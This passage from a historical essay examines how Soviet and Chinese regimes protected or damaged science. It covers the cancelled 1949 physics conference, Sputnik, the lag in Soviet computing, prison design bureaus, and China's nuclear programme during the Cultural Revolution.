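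An organising committee under the deputy minister, Alexander Topchiev, held 41 long sessions to rehearse the speeches. The university side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often. At the end of January the newspaper *Pravda* intensified a campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of whom were Jews, and the speakers also took up that charge. Vavilov submitted a talk that the committee found too narrative and not militant enough. On its instructions, he reluctantly made his criticism of Soviet physicists harsher and removed his defence of Moisei Markov, who had published a sympathetic paper on Bohr's ideas.

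By mid-March the committee had reserved a hall for 600 people, printed invitations and drafted the final resolution. The draft blamed Ioffe and Lev Landau for grovelling to the West, Kapitsa for cosmopolitanism, and Markov and Yakov Frenkel for spreading idealist aspects of physical theories. It also proposed new editors for the journals and more research money for the universities, but it did not propose to ban any theory. Kojevnikov says nobody on the committee had accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism, and concludes that the meeting would have seriously changed the hierarchy of physicists but left their theories legal.

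### Who stopped the conference

The conference never took place. In the familiar story, Beria asked Kurchatov whether physicists should give up relativity and quantum mechanics because they were idealist. Kurchatov answered that the bomb relied on both theories, and Beria told Stalin, who cancelled the conference. A review of Holloway's book, also titled *Stalin and the Bomb*, quotes Stalin as telling Beria to "Leave them in peace" and adding that they could always shoot the physicists later.

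The details vary. In another version, Kurchatov warned Stalin himself. TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb* places the remark about shooting at times when Beria wanted to arrest scientists. Stories passed on by word of mouth change in this way, which does not make the original false.

Holloway accepts the story. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) supports it by arguing more broadly that physicists repeatedly used the bomb to protect themselves from ideological attack in the 1940s and 1950s. It is also plausible that Beria, who was responsible for testing a bomb that year, did not want his experts distracted by a week of denunciations. Such a conversation need not have left a written record.

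Kojevnikov rejects the story because he found no document supporting it and no sign that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision. He adds that nobody could say, even unofficially, that true philosophy might harm true physics, and that Kurchatov's position was not yet secure because he had not built a bomb. The documents show that on 2 April Kaftanov proposed holding the conference on 10 May, in a letter that Vavilov had not signed this time. On 9 April Dmitry Shepilov, the head of the party's propaganda department, reported to the Secretariat that the conference was badly prepared and recommended postponing it, but gave no new date. The Secretariat agreed, apparently without much discussion. Vavilov seems to have been there to propose Topchiev for full membership of the Academy, which may have been part of a bargain. In October an official filed Kaftanov's papers with a note that the Secretariat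 had cancelled the conference.

Two of Kojevnikov's objections are weaker than the others. Kurchatov could have warned about delays without criticising Marxist philosophy. Nor was he a marginal figure: his *Handwritten notes* (1946) come from a meeting with Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, and by 1949 he had two working reactors. But the surviving papers describe how the meeting could have been cancelled without Stalin's involvement, and no comparable evidence supports the Kurchatov story. Shepilov's vague wording fits either account, because a superior could have told him to write it. Pechenkin also finds no documented reason for the cancellation, so the question remains open, though the bureaucratic explanation is somewhat better supported.

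The content of the draft resolution matters more than who stopped it. If Kurchatov did intervene, he probably saved people's positions rather than the theory of relativity. A purge could still have damaged physics badly, as the German expulsions had, and several of the main targets were Jews. It might also have put opponents of relativity in charge of journals and appointments, where they could have done more harm later. Some of this happened anyway on a smaller scale. Ioffe gave up the directorship of his institute in 1950, and the Academy quietly reduced the number of Jewish directors.

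### Whether regimes spare the sciences they need

The conference, the usual evidence that dictators leave useful sciences alone, supports that claim less strongly than it seems to. If Kojevnikov is right, physics escaped through skill or luck in party politics. If Holloway is right, the regime's need for physics did protect it, but only because a physicist whom the leaders had reason to trust explained the danger in time.

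The protection did not cover everyone. Kojevnikov says that critics in the committee spared people who worked on the bomb, yet the draft resolution condemned Landau, whom Chernyshev lists among the project's important participants. It is also unclear whether physics survived because of the bomb. Soviet ideologists also attacked quantum chemistry, especially the theory of resonance, which describes some molecules as blends of several structures. Pechenkin finds that the campaigns in both fields encouraged conformity and helped orthodox careerists, but led to no arrests or significant changes of personnel. Chemistry had no equivalent of Kurchatov's story, yet it also escaped anything like the destruction of genetics.

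Stalin needed food as well as bombs, yet he backed Lysenko. A ruler's need for a science protects it only when he can tell which experts will deliver. Beria could see for himself whether the bomb exploded on the day of the test, while Lysenko could blame a poor harvest on saboteurs or the weather. The physicists could also point out that the Americans had already built a working bomb.

In the 1930s they had no such argument, and the Great Purge hit physics hard. The police shot Lev Shubnikov, who ran a low-temperature laboratory in Kharkov, and Matvei Bronstein, a gifted young theorist in Leningrad. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991, the same historian under another spelling) describes how Kapitsa wrote to Stalin and other leaders on behalf of arrested colleagues. The police released the theorist Vladimir Fock within days in 1937, and released Landau in 1939 after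 holding him for a year. Ivan Obreimov, the first director of the Kharkov institute, spent about three years in prison and camps. Kapitsa never questioned the purge itself. He argued only that the country needed each scientist, and several of his appeals failed.

Kapitsa had unusual access because the government had gone to great trouble to keep him. He had worked in Cambridge for 13 years when officials barred him from returning there after a visit home in 1934. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment for it. In 1945 he joined the Special Committee and soon fell out with Beria. On 3 October he complained to Stalin about Beria's rudeness, and in November he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. The two men were also fighting over Kapitsa's oxygen industry, where Beria wanted to appoint one of Kapitsa's critics as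 Kapitsa's deputy.

Stalin let Kapitsa leave the bomb project and in 1946 removed him from all his official posts, including director of his own institute. The government did not arrest him, but he spent several years out of public view, working in a laboratory at his country house. He regained his institute in 1955, after Stalin had died and the new leaders had shot Beria.

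## The Soviet lead in space and lag in computing

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb after the Americans had, but it was the first to put a satellite into orbit, with Sputnik on 4 October 1957, and the first to send a person around the Earth, with Yuri Gagarin on 12 April 1961. Its engineers were building some of Europe's fastest computers at the time, yet by the 1970s they were copying American machines that were already out of date. The same party ran both industries, and the armed forces were the main customer of both, so comparing them holds many factors constant.

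### The missile behind Sputnik

Both space firsts depended on a rocket developed as a weapon. In May 1946 the government set up a special committee for rockets, modelled on Beria's committee for the atomic bomb. Both committees took priority over housing and consumer goods. According to the historian Slava Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, they had virtually unlimited funds and could take materials and workers from any part of the economy.

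In 1954 the Soviet government ordered engineers under Sergei Korolev, who had spent six years as a prisoner under Stalin, to build a missile that could reach the United States. Early Soviet hydrogen bombs were heavy, so the missile had to carry a warhead of about five tonnes. American engineers expected lighter warheads and planned a smaller missile. The Soviet Union got the more powerful rocket partly because its bomb designers were behind the Americans.

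Soviet engineers had trouble building one very large combustion chamber that burned steadily, so Korolev's missile, the R-7, used many small ones. ASK Magazine (2013) describes how the missile spread its thrust over twenty nozzles in five engine assemblies. The R-7 was a poor weapon because it took hours to prepare and needed enormous launch pads, and the army deployed only a handful. But it was an excellent space launcher, and its descendants were still carrying crews into orbit sixty years later.

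The satellite was the engineers' idea. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* says that rocket builders in both countries had to work to get their leaders interested in space. Korolev wrote to the government in January 1957 and got permission in February. The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered* adds that the permission depended on one or two successful missile flights, and the R-7 failed several times that summer. It finally flew a simulated nuclear strike in August. After Sputnik, Khrushchev called Korolev back from a holiday, and a second satellite, carrying a dog, went up within a month.

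The United States could probably have launched the first satellite. The first part of *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017) reports that the US Army launched a Jupiter C missile in September 1956 with a dummy fourth stage full of sand. A working stage might have put a small satellite into orbit, but the government had given the satellite project to the navy. Sputnik was therefore weak evidence that American rocketry was behind, except in how much weight its rockets could lift. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, while the first American satellite, launched four months later, weighed 14.

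Weight mattered more for Gagarin's flight, because his capsule weighed nearly five tonnes. Korolev had won support for the capsule by designing it to carry either a cosmonaut or spy cameras. The Americans did not put a person into orbit until February 1962.

Sputnik is only a partial counterexample to Michael Polanyi's argument against central planning. Nobody had launched a satellite before, but physicists had long known the speed needed to reach orbit, so the engineers could work out in advance what the rocket had to do.

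### The lost Moon race

President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, but the Soviet government did not approve its own until August 1964. It assigned the landing to Korolev's bureau and a crewed flight around the Moon to a rival bureau under Vladimir Chelomey. NASA's history of the Soviet programme shows that in September 1965 the two bureaus were still offering competing upper stages for the flight around the Moon.

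Korolev had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, who wanted toxic propellants that ignite on contact. Korolev refused and turned to a designer of aircraft engines, whose rocket engines were much smaller than the Americans'. Korolev's Moon rocket, the N1, therefore needed thirty engines in its first stage, while the American Saturn V needed five. To save time and money, the programme never built a stand to test the whole first stage before flight.

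The N1 flew four times, in February and July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972, and failed each time before its first stage had finished firing. The second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. In 1974 Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau and stopped the project.

Big Think blames the defeat on Korolev's death in January 1966. His successor had less influence, but by then the programme had already started late and chosen the thirty engines. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) reports that participants and journalists kept returning to the quarrel between Korolev and Glushko, though gridlock among managers, technical limits and shortages had troubled the N1 from the start. These explanations are compatible, since a better-funded project could have survived a quarrel over fuel.

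Nothing in Marxist doctrine conflicted with any of these rockets, so doctrine explains neither the early lead nor the later defeat. The N1 also shows that a clear goal was not enough. The bomb and the R-7 had the army's support and first claim on resources, whereas the generals had little interest in the Moon and wanted more missiles. The United States had a much larger economy and one civilian agency in charge, and it mobilised for the Moon more thoroughly than the Soviet Union did.

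### The campaign against cybernetics

Computing, unlike rocketry, came under ideological attack. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which argued that control and communication work in fundamentally the same way in machines, animals and societies. American magazines soon compared computers to brains. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, the science editor of a Moscow literary newspaper, mocked this as a capitalist dream of replacing class-conscious workers with obedient robots. Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) says that Agapov had not read Wiener's book and took what he knew from an issue of *Time*, possibly mostly from its cover.

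Other writers took the article as a signal from the authorities, and Soviet libraries withdrew Wiener's book. Philosophers accused cybernetics of idealism for treating information as separate from matter. They also accused it of reducing thought to mechanical connections.

Little evidence suggests that Stalin directed the campaign against cybernetics. *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union* dates its peak to October 1953, seven months after his death, and quotes Yuri Zhdanov, the party's head of science, as recalling that Stalin "never opposed cybernetics". The critics were mostly journalists, psychologists and philosophers who did not want to run computer laboratories, so computing had no equivalent of Lysenko, who had gained control of Soviet biology.

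### Military computers

In January 1950, four months before Agapov's article, the government secretly ordered two large digital computers. The Academy of Sciences was to build the BESM, and an industrial ministry was to build the Strela. Their designers protected the work by not defending cybernetics against its critics and by presenting computers as plain calculating tools. In a secret report of 1952, Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM, and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh called comparisons between computers and brains "totally absurd" and asked for urgent measures to catch up with the Americans.

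Engineers wrote "storage" instead of "memory". The editor of a translation of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, retitled it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". Gerovitch found that, with such changes, most translations of Western computer books appeared within two years of the originals. The critics tolerated this compartmentalisation within a single field, and some of them praised the computer as a real scientific achievement.

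Soviet engineers who called the computer a giant calculator could hardly recommend it to biologists or economists, but those users had little chance of getting one anyway. Georgy Grechko, later a cosmonaut, worked on the BESM in the mid-1950s and recalled that the bomb designers had it by day and Korolev's people by night. The chemical industry got perhaps half an hour. A commission recommended setting aside at least 20 per cent of the Academy's computer time for unclassified science, but its members were all leading defence researchers, and they largely ignored the recommendation.

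Scientists who worked on military computing ended the ideological dispute over cybernetics. In August 1955 three of them published a defence of the field in a philosophy journal that had attacked it. They argued, in effect, that cybernetics worked and so must be ideologically acceptable. In 1961 the Communist Party's new programme named cybernetics as one of the sciences that would help to build communism.

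American officials expected this support to produce results. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage", and that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole industries. His forecast overestimated Soviet technology, which many people had underestimated before Sputnik.

### Copying IBM

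Soviet computer designers were good. In December 1951 Lebedev and fewer than thirty others in Kiev completed the MESM, the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe. His BESM-6 of 1967 was ten times as fast as any earlier Soviet computer. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) calls its technology entirely home-grown, while TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing* says much of it was stolen from IBM. The first description is closer to historians' usual view, though Soviet designers certainly read Western publications.

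Between 1966 and 1968 (accounts differ on the year), the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. The decision was defensible because Soviet factories made many incompatible models with few programs, and a machine compatible with IBM's could use software that had taken Americans years to write. Lebedev opposed the plan because copying a finished product meant starting several years behind. Holloway (2019), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, describes a wider Soviet habit of refusing to support an original idea until someone in the West was working on it. Officials did not wholly trust their own scientists, so they treated Western interest as proof that an idea was worth funding.

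The table gives several measures of the gap. Gerovitch found the figures for 1950 and 1952 in Moscow archives, and the comparison for 1967 comes from *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2*. The later dates are approximate.

| Date | Soviet position | Western position |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | The head of the Academy's computer institute put the lag at 10–15 years | – |
| 1952 | 3 large computers under construction | 11 running in the United States and 10 under construction |
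| 1967 | BESM-6 completed | The fastest American computers were a little over twice as fast |
| 1972 | First copies of the System/360 | IBM had announced it in 1964 and its successor in 1970 |
| Late 1970s | Copy of the Intel 8080 microprocessor | Intel had introduced it in 1974 |
| Mid-1980s | Copy of the Intel 8086 microprocessor | Intel had introduced it in 1978 |

The estimate for 1950 is too pessimistic. The first large American electronic computer was then less than five years old, so nobody could have been ten years behind, and the institute's director was urging his staff to work faster. The MESM ran about three and a half years after the first stored-program computer in Britain. The gap in design thus seems to have been small until the 1960s and to have grown as engineers put more of the computer onto chips. The gap in the number of computers was large throughout. According to *The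 Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, factories made only 355 BESM-6 machines and were still making them in 1987, twenty years after the first.

A stolen or purchased chip shows how its circuits are arranged, but not how to make millions of chips with few defects. Mass production depends on purer chemicals, cleaner rooms, better lenses and people who have run the process before. Theft had helped more with the atomic bomb because the Soviet Union needed only a few working devices and could spend almost anything on them.

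### Why the gap widened

The campaign against cybernetics delayed the Russian edition of Wiener's book by ten years and discouraged some uses of computers, but it cannot explain the widening gap in semiconductors. Soviet computers came closest to the best American ones about ten years after the party accepted cybernetics, and then fell further behind. If the campaign had caused the lag, the gap should have narrowed once the campaign ended, as it eventually did in genetics.

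Secrecy did more damage. The Academy and the ministry were competing to have their own computers mass-produced, and they hid technical details from each other. In 1955 an engineer at the Academy's institute complained that his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about the ministry's. Censors blocked the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers for two years, though its author had used only published sources, and then allowed it only as a classified book. The Soviet Union did not publicly admit to having modern digital computers until October 1955. These restrictions barely hurt the bomb designers, who had their own computers and could talk to one another, but kept skills from reaching other factories and universities.

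Secrecy does not fully explain the Soviet lag, because American computing also began as secret military work. American firms that had built machines for the armed forces soon sold computers to banks and insurers, and used the income to develop their next models. Soviet designers depended on a few official patrons. In 1954 two engineers in a Moscow laboratory argued for wider civilian use of computers, and one proposed using them for economic planning, but both spent the rest of their careers on military machines.

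The Hungarian economist János Kornai mostly blames central planning. In *Innovation and Dynamism*, he argues that every revolutionary new civilian product came from capitalism, and that socialism produced new military products at most. Under capitalism, an inventor rejected by one firm can try another, and success can bring an enormous reward. In a planned economy, the inventor had to persuade the responsible ministry. Factory managers also had reason to resist new models, since stopping production to introduce one could mean missing the year's target and losing a bonus. In 1989, *Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies* called the Western literature on how planning slowed innovation "vast and largely uncontroversial".

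Computers did not solve the problem. In the 1970s each ministry built its own information system, incompatible with the others, because none wanted to share its data or power. Nautilus reports that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron.

The historian Loren Graham objects to blaming communism. In *Lonely Ideas*, he finds that Russia has been good at inventing things and bad at profiting from them for three centuries. The arms works at Tula was among the world's best in 1826, but within thirty years Russian small-arms production was among the least developed in Europe. Soviet physicists later shared a Nobel Prize for the work behind the laser, but other countries built most of the laser industry. Besides authoritarian rule, Graham blames weak property rights, a lack of investors, corruption and a low opinion of business. In *Loren Graham* (2015), a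 review of the book, Sanja Tepavcevic observes that the aircraft designer Igor Sikorsky could not get the support he needed in democratic France either, and succeeded only in the United States. The Soviet record may therefore look poor partly because the United States was unusually successful.

East Germany tests Graham's argument because it had no such Russian history. It spent heavily on microelectronics and presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, but never managed to mass-produce it, while Japanese firms were already selling such chips in quantity. This suggests that planning did harm outside Russia too, though East Germany also faced Western export controls.

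The United States and its allies had restricted sales of advanced equipment to communist countries since about 1950. The controls did not stop Soviet engineers from designing a good computer, the BESM-6, but they probably mattered more once chipmaking needed specialised machines from many suppliers. American firms could buy these machines from Japan or the Netherlands, while Soviet factories had to make them, smuggle them or do without. Nobody knows exactly how much of the later lag the controls caused, but they would have done less harm if Soviet industry had been better at developing its own equipment.

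### Single missions and broad progress

Soviet planners did well when they could name one product, give it priority for resources and see for themselves whether it worked. Sputnik's radio signal confirmed within two hours of launch that the satellite was working. Planners had no such test for a better chip, because it depended on thousands of small improvements by different people, many of which no ministry would have known to order. The useful measure of progress was how many customers could do something new and at what price, and Soviet factories had little reason to find out.

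Central planning was part of Marxist doctrine, so dogma may still be partly to blame for the failure in computing. The government tried partial reforms of planning in the 1960s and 1970s, with little effect, but never gave up state ownership. It rejected specialists' proposals to use nationwide computer networks to run the economy. In December 1969 Leonid Brezhnev told the Central Committee that problems of administration were "in the first order political, not technical". He may have believed this, but he also had an obvious interest in keeping economic decisions with the party, and the two motives are hard to separate.

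The lag in computing eventually held back the weapons that the system was best at making, because accurate missiles and modern aircraft needed good electronics. Holloway notes that the Soviet Union never overtook the West technologically, even in the military field, which had the highest priority. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told an American journalist that his country would not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and he wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution.

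## Protected laboratories in Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China

Sergei Korolev, whose rocket launched Sputnik, spent most of the Second World War designing aircraft and engines as a prisoner of the Soviet secret police. His prison was a protected enclave, meaning a laboratory, design bureau or closed city where the authorities partly shield specialists from ideological control. It was protected compared with the gold mine in the far east where the police had first sent him, and where he nearly died.

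A protected laboratory needs a patron who wants a result and is powerful enough to keep the police, party activists and rival scientists away from the people who can produce it. In return for working under secrecy and supervision, they usually get better food, foreign literature and permission to disagree about technical questions. The American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos was also secret and guarded, to stop information from leaking. Soviet and Chinese laboratories needed protection from their own regime's political campaigns as well.

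### Arresting the people the air force needed

The Soviet secret police began using imprisoned engineers as designers around 1930, when the government was blaming industrial failures on sabotage by specialists trained before the revolution. Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitri Grigorovich designed a successful fighter, the I-5, in a Moscow prison. Prisoners called the prison design bureaus *sharashki*, from slang for a shoddy business. According to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, prisoners in Leningrad helped design the secret police headquarters.

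The Great Purge sent many more specialists to the camps. On 21 October 1937 the police arrested the entire directorate of the Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute, the country's main centre for aircraft research, according to Aviation Week's *The Weekly Debrief*. The prisoners included Andrei Tupolev, the leading designer of Soviet bombers. VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016) says that the police accused dozens of other prominent people in the aviation industry and executed many of them. The New Statesman (2016) reports that the police arrested more than 100 physicists in Leningrad alone in 1937 and 1938. Zakharov and Sonin (2025) calculate in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* that the police also arrested almost two thirds of the army's 1,863 most senior officers and executed almost half.

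Rocket engineers were especially vulnerable because they had relied on one patron. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, in charge of the army's equipment, had funded them and tried to keep rocketry under military control. The economic historian Mark Harrison recounts in *The Market for Inventions* that the police arrested Tukhachevsky in May 1937 and began arresting the rocket engineers in October. In June 1938 they arrested Korolev, who received a ten-year sentence as a Trotskyist saboteur. Employees at another bureau Tukhachevsky had founded denounced one another until it collapsed. Harrison calls the result a complete break in rocket research. German army engineers were developing the V-2 in the same years.

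Lavrenty Beria took over the secret police in 1938 and created a department to put the surviving specialists to work. Leonid Kerber, who worked in Tupolev's prison bureau, wrote in his memoirs that the police asked Tupolev to list arrested specialists he could use. Tupolev did not know who was in prison and feared that the police would arrest anyone he named. He eventually listed about 200 people, reasoning that they could not all be in prison, but nearly all of them were.

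### Inside a prison design bureau

The rules are best described for OKB-16, a bureau in Kazan where imprisoned engineers worked on aircraft engines. According to Nuriev's *Labour equivalent to a feat*, the aircraft industry set the bureau's tasks, while the secret police guarded the prisoners and appointed the head, a captain of state security. Such officers had technical training but often understood little of the work. The bureau held perhaps 25 to 35 imprisoned specialists, with 20 to 25 free employees as assistants and support staff. The free employees had to promise to discuss only work with the prisoners and could not even ask their surnames.

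Conditions in the prison laboratories were far better than in a labour camp. According to HistoryNet, the guards did not starve or torture Tupolev's group, which received its specifications from Stalin through Beria. Good work could lead to early release. In June 1945 the director of the Kazan factory asked the authorities to free prisoners who had improved a fighter engine and to clear their records.

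The treatment of Alexei Charomsky, who designed diesel engines for aircraft, shows how wasteful the system was. When his engine developed faults in production, the factory and the design institute blamed each other. The police arrested Charomsky and several assistants, then decided that the air force urgently needed the engine and put him in charge of a prison bureau to finish it. Nuriev also reports that in 1940 officials searched the whole camp system for engine specialists to send to Kazan, many of whom had been working on engines before their arrest.

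### How well the prisoners worked

The prison bureaus produced some excellent aircraft. Vladimir Petlyakov's imprisoned team designed a fast escort fighter, and in 1940 Stalin gave them 45 days to turn it into a dive bomber. The resulting Pe-2 entered service in March 1941, and HistoryNet calls it the country's most successful twin-engine aeroplane of the war. Tupolev's Tu-2 bomber first flew in January 1941 and performed even better in tests, according to Weapons and Warfare.

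Nobody seems to have systematically compared imprisoned designers with free ones, but a rough comparison suggests that prison gave designers no advantage. Free designers produced the Il-2 attack aircraft and the Yak fighters in the same years and under similar pressure. Polikarpov designed his most famous fighter, the I-16, after his release. The prisoners included several of the country's most experienced designers, so if captivity did no harm, they could be expected to do at least as well as their free colleagues.

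Harrison raises the possibility that terror may even have helped Soviet research. Officials couldn't tell good projects from bad ones, so a safe, well-paid research job would have attracted people with little talent. Danger might have driven those people away, while the best designers stayed because they cared more about aircraft than safety. Some of Harrison's own evidence counts against this. Officials broke off rocket research in 1938 but kept funding steam-powered aircraft, a dead end, until 1939. The argument also relies heavily on Tupolev and Korolev, who survived, and nobody knows what the aircraft designer Konstantin Kalinin would have built if the police had not shot him.

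In *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (2004), Harrison argues that officials couldn't command invention and had to let designers compete for funds. That competition probably explains more of the Soviet success than the terror does.

Prison research also seems to have been less successful where results were hard to check, as they were with Lysenko's crops. According to *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016), scientists in the Gulag's medical laboratories had to produce work that pleased the camp administrators.

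Tupolev was free by the end of 1941. After the war he copied the American B-29 bomber for Stalin, but his conviction stood until the mid-1950s. Russia has continued to arrest useful experts since the end of communism, and Aviation Week compares recent cases against scientists who worked on hypersonic weapons with the arrests of 1937.

### The closed cities

The nuclear programme used a more comfortable kind of enclave. Sarov, where Yuli Khariton's team designed the bombs, disappeared from public maps. Its scientists had good housing and food, while prisoners did the construction work nearby. The scientists could not leave without permission, and the most important had bodyguards who also watched them.

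Scientists in the protected laboratories could say things that were dangerous elsewhere, though how much depended on their rank. Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that a commission came to Sarov around 1950 to check the political views of senior staff, and asked him about the chromosome theory of heredity, the core of the banned genetics. He said he thought it was correct, and the commission let the matter drop. His colleague Lev Altshuler gave the same answer and nearly lost his job. Sakharov and another physicist had to ask one of Beria's deputies to let Altshuler stay.

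Research in a banned science could also continue in a protected laboratory if it had a military use. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky was close to death in a labour camp when officials in the nuclear programme found him. From 1947 he headed the radiation biology division of Laboratory B, a prison laboratory in the Urals, and he kept the post after the ban on genetics in 1948. But he could not teach university students there or publish openly.

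A protected laboratory is safer when its patron's enemies also want what it makes. In June 1953 Stalin's successors arrested Beria, the patron of both the prison bureaus and the nuclear programme. The prison bureaus closed that year, but the nuclear programme went to a new ministry, and its scientists tested Sakharov's hydrogen bomb in August as planned. By then every Soviet leader wanted nuclear weapons, whereas the rocket engineers under Tukhachevsky had depended on his favour alone.

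### China's bomb and its foreign-trained designers

In 1955 Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union at first trained Chinese engineers, supplied missiles derived from the V-2, and helped design a uranium enrichment plant. In 1957 it promised a sample atomic bomb, but withdrew the promise in 1959 and recalled its advisers in 1960. Chinese scientists kept working through the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and tested a bomb on 16 October 1964.

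The missile programme's leading scientist was Qian Xuesen, who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and had questioned German rocket engineers for the American military in 1945. In 1950 the American government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist. It kept him from leaving until 1955, then sent him to China as part of negotiations over American prisoners there. His treatment fits Bertrand Russell's warning that bigotry might damage American research too, although the United States had enough other rocket engineers to manage without him.

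China had very few such people, and most of them had trained abroad. Qian Sanqiang, who organised much of the early nuclear research, had worked in Paris, and Deng Jiaxian, who led the design of the first bomb, had a doctorate from Purdue University in the United States. In 1999 the government honoured 23 scientists for their work on the bombs, missiles and satellite, and all but two had studied or worked in other countries. One of the two, Yu Min, was the theorist most responsible for the hydrogen bomb. He had studied in Beijing, which shows that China could train a first-rate weapons physicist itself when its universities were functioning.

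### The hydrogen bomb and the Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies of socialism inside the party and the educated classes. Universities stopped teaching, and students organised as Red Guards attacked their professors. Yet China tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967. It had moved from its first atomic test to a full-scale hydrogen bomb faster than any of the four earlier nuclear powers.

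| Country | First atomic test | First full test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

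France was a democracy with no official doctrine and a much richer economy, yet it took three times as long as China to get from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb. This comparison makes China look somewhat faster than it was, because Chinese theorists had started on the hydrogen bomb in about 1960, well before the country's first atomic test. Yu Min's group found a workable design in late 1965, before the Cultural Revolution began. The 1967 test is therefore better evidence of what Chinese science could do before the upheaval than during it. Once the upheaval began, the enclave kept factories and test crews working long enough to finish the bomb.

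China's prime minister, Zhou Enlai, chaired the committee that oversaw the nuclear programme, and Marshal Nie Rongzhen ran military research. They put troops in charge of important institutes and told Red Guards to stay away. In August 1966 Zhou also listed prominent people whom nobody was to attack, and Mao approved the list.

Their protection often failed. On 8 June 1968 members of a workers' faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist with a British doctorate who ran the missile programme's materials institute. Zhou then ordered officials to list key specialists for soldiers to guard. That October Zhao Jiuzhang, a Berlin-trained meteorologist who had helped found the satellite programme, killed himself after months of persecution. In 1969 army officers sent to restore order at the weapons base in Qinghai began their own purge, in which dozens of people died.

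Protection was weaker in China than in the late Stalinist Soviet Union, partly because of who persecuted the scientists. The Soviet secret police both threatened the physicists and guarded them, so an order from Beria was enough to protect them. Zhou had to restrain rival crowds that all claimed to be following Mao, and he could not openly oppose the campaign.

Even technical decisions could require Zhou Enlai's help. Sun Jiadong, who led the design of the first satellite, recalled that workers had fixed metal badges of Mao to its instruments, which added weight, but nobody dared to remove them. When Sun raised the problem, Zhou remarked that even the Great Hall of the People didn't have Mao's portrait everywhere. The engineers took off the badges, and the satellite went into orbit on 24 April 1970, broadcasting a song in praise of Mao.

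### What an enclave cannot supply

An enclave recruits people whom schools and universities have already trained. Soviet universities stayed open under Stalin, so Sarov could hire new physicists every year. Chinese universities admitted almost nobody between 1966 and 1970, then took small numbers of students chosen largely for their political records. Competitive entrance exams returned only in 1977. The bomb designers of 1967 had finished their studies long before the closures, but there were fewer people to succeed them. China's first intercontinental missile, approved in 1965, first flew its full range in 1980. Political turmoil, poverty and the difficulty of the task all contributed to that delay, and it is hard to say how much the closed universities added.

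Secrecy also keeps an enclave's discoveries from spreading. In 1967 the Chinese military began a secret search for malaria drugs, mainly to help North Vietnamese soldiers. In 1971 the chemist Tu Youyou and her colleagues, who were searching old Chinese medical texts, extracted the substance now called artemisinin from a plant. It became one of the world's most important malaria drugs and won Tu a Nobel Prize in 2015. So an enclave could make new discoveries as well as catch up, and Mao's enthusiasm for traditional medicine even helped. But the researchers did not publish the discovery until 1977, and the drug became the standard treatment worldwide only in the 2000s, a delay only partly due to secrecy.

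Patrons also protect only the fields they can see a use for. From 1968 a group in the Chinese Academy of Sciences campaigned against Einstein's theory of relativity as bourgeois idealism, while the bomb designers went on using it. When the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his colleagues published a paper on cosmology in 1972, critics attacked the idea that the universe had a beginning as contrary to Marxism. Cosmology had no military patron to defend it. It probably didn't matter to China's military power, but nuclear physics had no military importance before 1939 either.

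### Whether ideology costs little where power is at stake

These cases give some support to the view that dogmatic rulers can protect the science their power depends on. China built a hydrogen bomb faster than France, and Stalin's prisoners designed some of his best bombers. Both countries remained dangerous to rival governments despite the Cultural Revolution and the Great Purge.

But the protection usually came late. Beria's department gathered engineers after the police had shot many of their colleagues, and Zhou's guard list came after Yao's murder. Neither regime suffered the full effect of these losses at once, because each had inherited people trained in earlier years or at foreign universities. The view is therefore most convincing for a single project that a government can finish within about ten years with people it already has. Over a longer period, military power depends on universities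 and on fields that no patron yet values, which neither Stalin nor Mao reliably protected.

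## False reporting and disaster in Mao's China and at Chernobyl

China's leaders could judge their bomb designers by whether a test succeeded, but they had no such check on the harvest and relied on reports from officials who might lose their posts, or worse, for disappointing them. Information distortion occurs when people give their superiors false reports, or withhold information, because telling the truth is dangerous. It contributed to the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. A milder form contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986.

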